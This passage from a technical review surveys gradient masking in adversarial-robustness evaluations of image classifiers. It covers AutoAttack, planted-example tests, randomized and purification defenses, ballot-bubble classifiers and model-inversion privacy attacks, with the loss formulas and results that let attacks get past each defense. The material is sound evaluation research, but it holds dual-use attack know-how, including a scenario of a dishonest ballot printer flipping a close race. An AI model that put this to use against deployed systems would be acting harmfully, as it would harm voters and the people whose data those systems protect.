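Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a defense cannot flatten it by enlarging its logits. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses only the difference of logits, so it changes with their scale.

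AutoAttack aims for nine wrong classes in turn, using a targeted version of the loss:

DLR_t(x, y) = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the original would fix the loss at −1 if the target t were the third-ranked class, giving the attack no gradient to follow.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes without estimating a gradient. Croce and Hein included it partly because gradient masking should not affect it.

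AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of the 49 non-random models tested. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 41.16% with the DLR loss. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

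On MNIST, Square Attack did at least as well as each of the three gradient attacks on all nine models. This is one of the 2018 warning signs, yet at least one of the models was still robust, with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack left that model at 94.88% and Square Attack left it at 93.97%, so the best gradient attack had overestimated its robust accuracy by less than two points. A warning sign shows that an attack can be improved, but not how much accuracy a better attack would remove.

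Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. Its settings are fixed, so it does not adapt to the defense being tested.

### Planting adversarial examples

The 2019 checklist had suggested trying new attacks on models built to be vulnerable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a standard test of whether an attack is strong enough for a given defense. The test modifies the defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds one.

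The test keeps every layer of the network except the last. Around each test image, the researchers draw random points well inside the budget and one or more points on its edge. They train a new last layer to assign one label to the image and the inner points and another label to the edge points. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each edge point is an adversarial example for the original image. Otherwise, they skip the image. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones, since that range can determine whether an attack works.

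The researchers then run the attack from the original evaluation on the modified network and score it by the share of images on which it succeeds. For comparison, they also try random points, using about as many queries as the attack did. If random sampling also succeeds on most images, the test is too easy for them to learn much about the attack.

A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted examples, and the attack must fool the classifier without triggering the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the second version the attack must find planted examples that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

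Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 weak evaluations from peer-reviewed papers, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks, which passed the test.

An attack that fails the test cannot support a claim of robustness, although the defense may still be sound. Passing is weaker evidence, because two of the 13 weak evaluations passed and the planted examples may be easier to find than the original network's adversarial examples.

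### Defenses that pass the tests

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues cited eight papers that treated the absence of the five signs as proof that a defense did not rely on masking. Their counterexample was parametric noise injection (PNI), a defense that adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations each time the network runs. The noise in each layer is scaled by the spread of that layer's values and by a factor learned during adversarial training.

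Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Against PGD with ten steps and five restarts, it kept 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with noise in the weights. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. All five variants of PNI that they tried at this budget showed the same pattern.

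PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that report instead of repeating the tests on their own networks. Their results are at least consistent with it, since PGD still did better than a one-step attack. The noise probably made each gradient less accurate but still useful, so more steps and a larger budget would still help. The noise would also weaken black-box attacks, which would hide the difference between them and white-box attacks. The counterexample is less damaging to the 2019 checklist, which already included averaging over randomness.

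The signs can also be absent when a defense has no randomness. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained normally except for a limit on the size of each weight update. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network kept 54.0% accuracy against a one-step attack, 41.0% against SPSA and 11.5% against PGD. Doubling the budget reduced accuracy against PGD to 4.0%, and removing the limit on perturbation size reduced it to zero. All these results were in the expected order, yet AutoAttack fooled the network on every image at 8/255. Another defense, Feature Scatter, kept 67.5% accuracy against PGD and 67.0% against SPSA, a difference too small to raise much suspicion, but only 39.0% against AutoAttack. Gomes called the signs crude and proposed measuring the degree of masking instead, for example by comparing the directions that one-step and multi-step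 attacks take.

AutoAttack can also miss masking. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network (the front end) before an image classifier. They trained only the front end, using adversarial examples and a tiny learning rate, for at most one pass through the training data. Gradient attacks then almost stopped working, even though the front end was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients pass through.

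They then combined three such models and chose one at random for each query. The table shows results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, with classifiers already adversarially trained at 2/255.

| Attack | Accuracy, single model | Accuracy, random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
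| Transfer attack that bypasses the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The transfer attack worked because the front end barely changed the image, so adversarial examples made on the classifiers alone usually still worked when the front end was added. Square Attack exposed the masking in the single model but had almost no effect on the ensemble, because the random choice of model interfered with its search. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, had a robust accuracy of 71.1%. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, but a researcher who ran AutoAttack privately could have mistaken 90.8% for a large advance.

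Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles of three different architectures without front ends. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to slightly below the members' average when PGD attacked each one separately, so randomness alone does not explain the failure. The front end disabled the gradient attacks, and the random choice of model disabled the black-box attack that should have revealed this. The older signs of masking were still useful. The accuracy of models with front ends fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, where an attacker can change every pixel completely.

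Researchers still use the signs to argue that a defense does not mask gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed a module that scales down some of a network's internal activations more than others. To rule out obfuscated gradients, they showed that accuracy fell with more PGD steps and with a larger budget, and that Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack's white-box attacks. PNI's designers reported that it also passed these checks.

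On a ResNet-18 with adversarial training, their module raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 9.5 points against 20-step PGD (from 49.12% to 58.66%), but by only 3.0 points against AutoAttack, a stronger test (from 44.28% to 47.28%). This suggests that much of the gain against PGD came from PGD working less well on the modified network. Gonçalves and colleagues did not report an attack designed for the module, so it is unclear whether the 3.0-point gain would hold against one.

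## 2020 to 2026: the same fault in later defenses and undefended models

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defenses tested them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the specific defense, which almost none had done three years earlier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only known techniques. They found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Gradient masking was only part of the problem, because in several cases the designers' attack optimized an objective that did not correspond to defeating the defense, so even a perfect search would have failed.

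One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask its gradient. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the strongest version, k is a tenth of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the output jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient at an image describes only the flat stretch around it.

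The k-Winners-Take-All paper used transfer attacks as its black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues objected that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or lower. The paper claimed 13.1% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues' attack estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget, which smoothed out the jumps. It reduced robust accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The activation function had therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

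### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere needs no adversarial training. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each before and after scaling it back up, and feeds the stack to one network. Small classifiers attached to several layers each produce class scores, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

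CrossMax should prevent one extreme layer from deciding the result. Suppose five layers score an image for "cat" and "dog". One gives 9 and 1, and the other four give 2 and 3. A plain average favors "cat" by 3.4 to 2.6. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives 0 and −8 for the first layer and −1 and 0 for the others. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it returns the third-highest score for each class, which is −1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so "dog" wins.

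Some good evidence supported the defense. It did well against AutoAttack, and an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. Attacks on robust models often do this, which suggested that the defense's gradient was useful to an attack. But the attack on the blank image could make changes of any size, so its success is weak evidence that the gradient is useful to an attack limited to small changes.

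Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used two existing tests and found signs of gradient masking. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random numbers constant. The second, from Zimmermann and colleagues, plants adversarial examples in the network, and the original attack passed it only 60% of the time.

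They then trained the defense with its designers' code and attacked it in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
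| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the randomness. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average, attacking that copy, and using the resulting images against the real defense. This worked better than attacking the real defense directly, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. That is probably because CrossMax makes each class's score depend on only a few of the layers' scores at a time, and which ones matter changes as the attack alters the image. EOT gave a smaller improvement. The tuning used more steps, more random draws and a loss based on logits. A second attack, built on Auto-PGD, ended at 13.8% on CIFAR-10, close to the first attack's result.

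Because of a bug, the published attack in the first version of this evaluation used perturbations ten times too large. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after k stages the total change could be k times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. The figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and using a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defense.

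### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used one in a preprocessor called DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to a classifier. On CIFAR-10, removing the noise takes 100 steps.

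A white-box attack has to differentiate through all 100 steps, and storing the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues therefore approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a related equation. They argued that masking was not responsible for their results because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did less damage than their gradient attacks. This argument is weak for a randomized defense because randomness also interferes with Square Attack's search, as Boytsov and colleagues later showed with their random ensemble.

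Later researchers replaced the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked a coarser version of the process whose steps were five times as large, so that ordinary differentiation fit in memory. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, aimed to compute the exact gradient using checkpointing, which saves only the partly cleaned image at each step, then recomputes and differentiates one step at a time on the backward pass. *ADBM* (2024) criticized other evaluations of DiffPure for using too few attack steps or random draws.

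Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reported faults in every earlier implementation they examined. In one fault, the solver and the recomputation could store time in different numerical formats, so the denoising network received slightly different time values on the two passes because of rounding. Another fault affected guided purifiers, which repeatedly compare the partly cleaned image with the input to preserve its content. The input also affects the result through these comparisons, but earlier code left that effect out of the gradient.

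Kassis and colleagues first tested DiffPure in the usual way, by purifying the final adversarial image once and checking the label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their attack with corrected gradients reduced accuracy to 48.05%, compared with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues reported. The two groups also used different attacks (AutoAttack and PGD), so the corrected gradients may not explain the whole difference.

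Kassis and colleagues made a closer comparison by correcting the gradients in two attacks designed for diffusion purification and rerunning them. Both the original and the corrected results count an image as broken if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. Faulty gradients had clearly inflated DiffPure's measured accuracy, which fell after the correction from 33.79% to 15.63% under the attack from *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) and from 22.66% to 10.16% under the attack from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

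The way errors are counted also matters. Wang and colleagues justified counting a single error as a successful attack by imagining an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, for instance when trying to log in, with new noise drawn on each attempt. This is a reasonable way to measure that risk, but the resulting accuracy is not comparable with the 62.11% from a single purification. Kassis and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the defense that purifies each image ten times and takes the most common label. A standard attack with corrected gradients left DiffPure with 17.19% accuracy when one error in ten was enough, and 39.45% under the majority vote. BPDA, an approximation that had worked well against PixelDefend, left 72.27% under the majority vote, so it missed many adversarial examples here.

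Researchers disagree about why ordinary attacks had struggled. Wang and colleagues blamed EOT, arguing that averaging gradients over all purifications makes the attack ineffective. They designed DiffHammer to concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues argue that this focus is unnecessary when the gradients are correct. Under the majority vote, DiffHammer broke only three more of 256 DiffPure images than the standard attack did, and it did considerably worse than that attack on a guided purifier. When one error in ten was enough, DiffHammer broke 18 more images on DiffPure, a difference Kassis and colleagues attribute to chance.

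MimicDiffusion had the most misleading result. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance, so the entire gradient passes through the guidance path, which earlier code omitted. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67% with one CIFAR-10 classifier. When the gradient included this path, robust accuracy under a majority vote of 128 purifications was 25.78%, lower than DiffPure's.

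Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with smooth changes spread over many neighboring pixels, reducing its accuracy under the majority vote to about 3% or less. That attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so it tests a different kind of robustness.

### Ballot readers without a defense

In all these cases, an added component interfered with the gradient. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found masking in ordinary classifiers with no defense. They trained six kinds of model to classify bubbles on paper ballots as marked or blank, as a vote-counting machine might. The attacker was a dishonest ballot printer who wanted blank bubbles to count as votes. Even a modest success rate could change the result of a close race where many voters leave the contest blank. In one worked example, an attack that succeeded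 on 10% of the targeted bubbles reversed a two-point margin.

Standard attacks often failed on the three convolutional networks because the networks saturated, as in defensive distillation. For one marked image, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank". The probability of "blank", about 3×10⁻⁴³, rounded to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient was also zero. A similar image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 still gave a usable gradient. Training probably drove the logits so far apart because most bubbles are very easy to classify.

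A random start does not reliably solve this, because the gradient can still be zero at the new point. Mahmood and colleagues instead used the numerator of AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss, which is the difference between the two logits. They dropped the denominator because it requires a third class. The table compares the two losses on two ResNet-20 networks, using Auto-PGD and 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly. One network was trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, while the other was also trained on artificial marks close to the boundary between marked and blank.

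| Training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

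The first row shows obvious masking. Accuracy rises with the budget and is still 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can turn any image into any other. When the attack uses the logit loss, the same network misclassifies every image at 4/255.

The network trained on clear bubbles also masks its gradient, since an attack using cross-entropy leaves its accuracy at 100% even at the maximum budget. An attack using the logit loss reduces accuracy to 0% at that budget but finds no adversarial examples at 8/255. This network therefore appears to be robust to small changes, probably because a blank bubble and a filled one differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel. Masking makes an attack's failure uninformative, but the model may still be robust. The robustness came with lower accuracy on a test set that included borderline marks, where this network was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 90.9%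 for the other.

### Attacks that reconstruct training data

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, October 2026) reported a similar fault in tests of privacy. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct the face of someone in a classifier's training data. A generator turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face, and the attacker follows the classifier's gradient to find a z whose face the classifier assigns to the chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face is recognizable as that person. The share of recognizable faces is a lower bound on how much the attacked classifier leaks, because a better attack might recover more.

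Researchers had often tested defenses with one fixed attack, even when the defense altered the gradients that this attack follows. Smith and colleagues kept its generator but changed its loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. One of their losses keeps a usable gradient when the classifier is already confident. For C people, it sets the desired probability of the chosen person slightly above 1:

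q = 1.05 − 0.05/C

The gradient at that person's logit is p − q, where p is the predicted probability. As p approaches 1, this gradient approaches −0.05(1 − 1/C) instead of zero, so the attack can keep improving the face.

On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces, the best of these attacks raised the share of recognizable reconstructions from 10.5% to 69.2% for NegLS, a defense that suppresses gradients, and from 40.1% to 87.3% for Trap-MID, another defense. The share also rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for an undefended model, so the standard attack was somewhat weak even without a defense. The much larger increase for NegLS suggests that most of its apparent privacy came from the attack's failure. The measured share also depends on the judge. For one adversarially trained model, the usual judge recognized 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained judge recognized 90.1% of the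 same images.

### Misleading scores as a deliberate defense

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues deliberately distort gradient information. The attacker they consider can only send images to an online classifier and read the probabilities it returns. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient, as SPSA does, or try random changes, as Square Attack does. Earlier defenses mostly added noise to the classifier's outputs, which an attacker can average out by repeating queries. The Gradient Confusion Defense uses no randomness, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

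Let f(x) be the gap between the two highest true probabilities, which the attacker wants to reduce, and let f̃(x) be the same gap in the returned probabilities. The defense chooses the returned probabilities to make

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩

as small as possible, and preferably negative. A negative value means that a step which appears to reduce the gap actually tends to increase it. The defense keeps the most likely label unchanged and limits the total change to the probabilities, so ordinary users lose no accuracy and still get approximate confidence scores.

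Javeri and colleagues tested the defense on three architectures, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against four query attacks. They reported that it protected better than earlier defenses of this kind and withstood adaptive attacks. This use of masking is more modest and defensible than the earlier ones, because they present it as a way to make attacks need more queries, possibly more than the attacker can make. Their mathematical argument is less conclusive than their experiments. They derive an upper limit on how far an attacker can remain from a stopping point after a given number of steps, and show that the defense raises this limit. A higher limit weakens the attacker's guarantee of success but does not prove that the attack slows down.

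The threat model leaves out attackers with access to the model, transfer attacks, and attacks that use only labels. Javeri and colleagues focus on attacks that use scores because these usually need fewer queries. But the defense never changes the top label, so an attacker who ignores the scores faces the undefended classifier. The substitute-network attack that Papernot and colleagues demonstrated in 2016 needed only the top labels.
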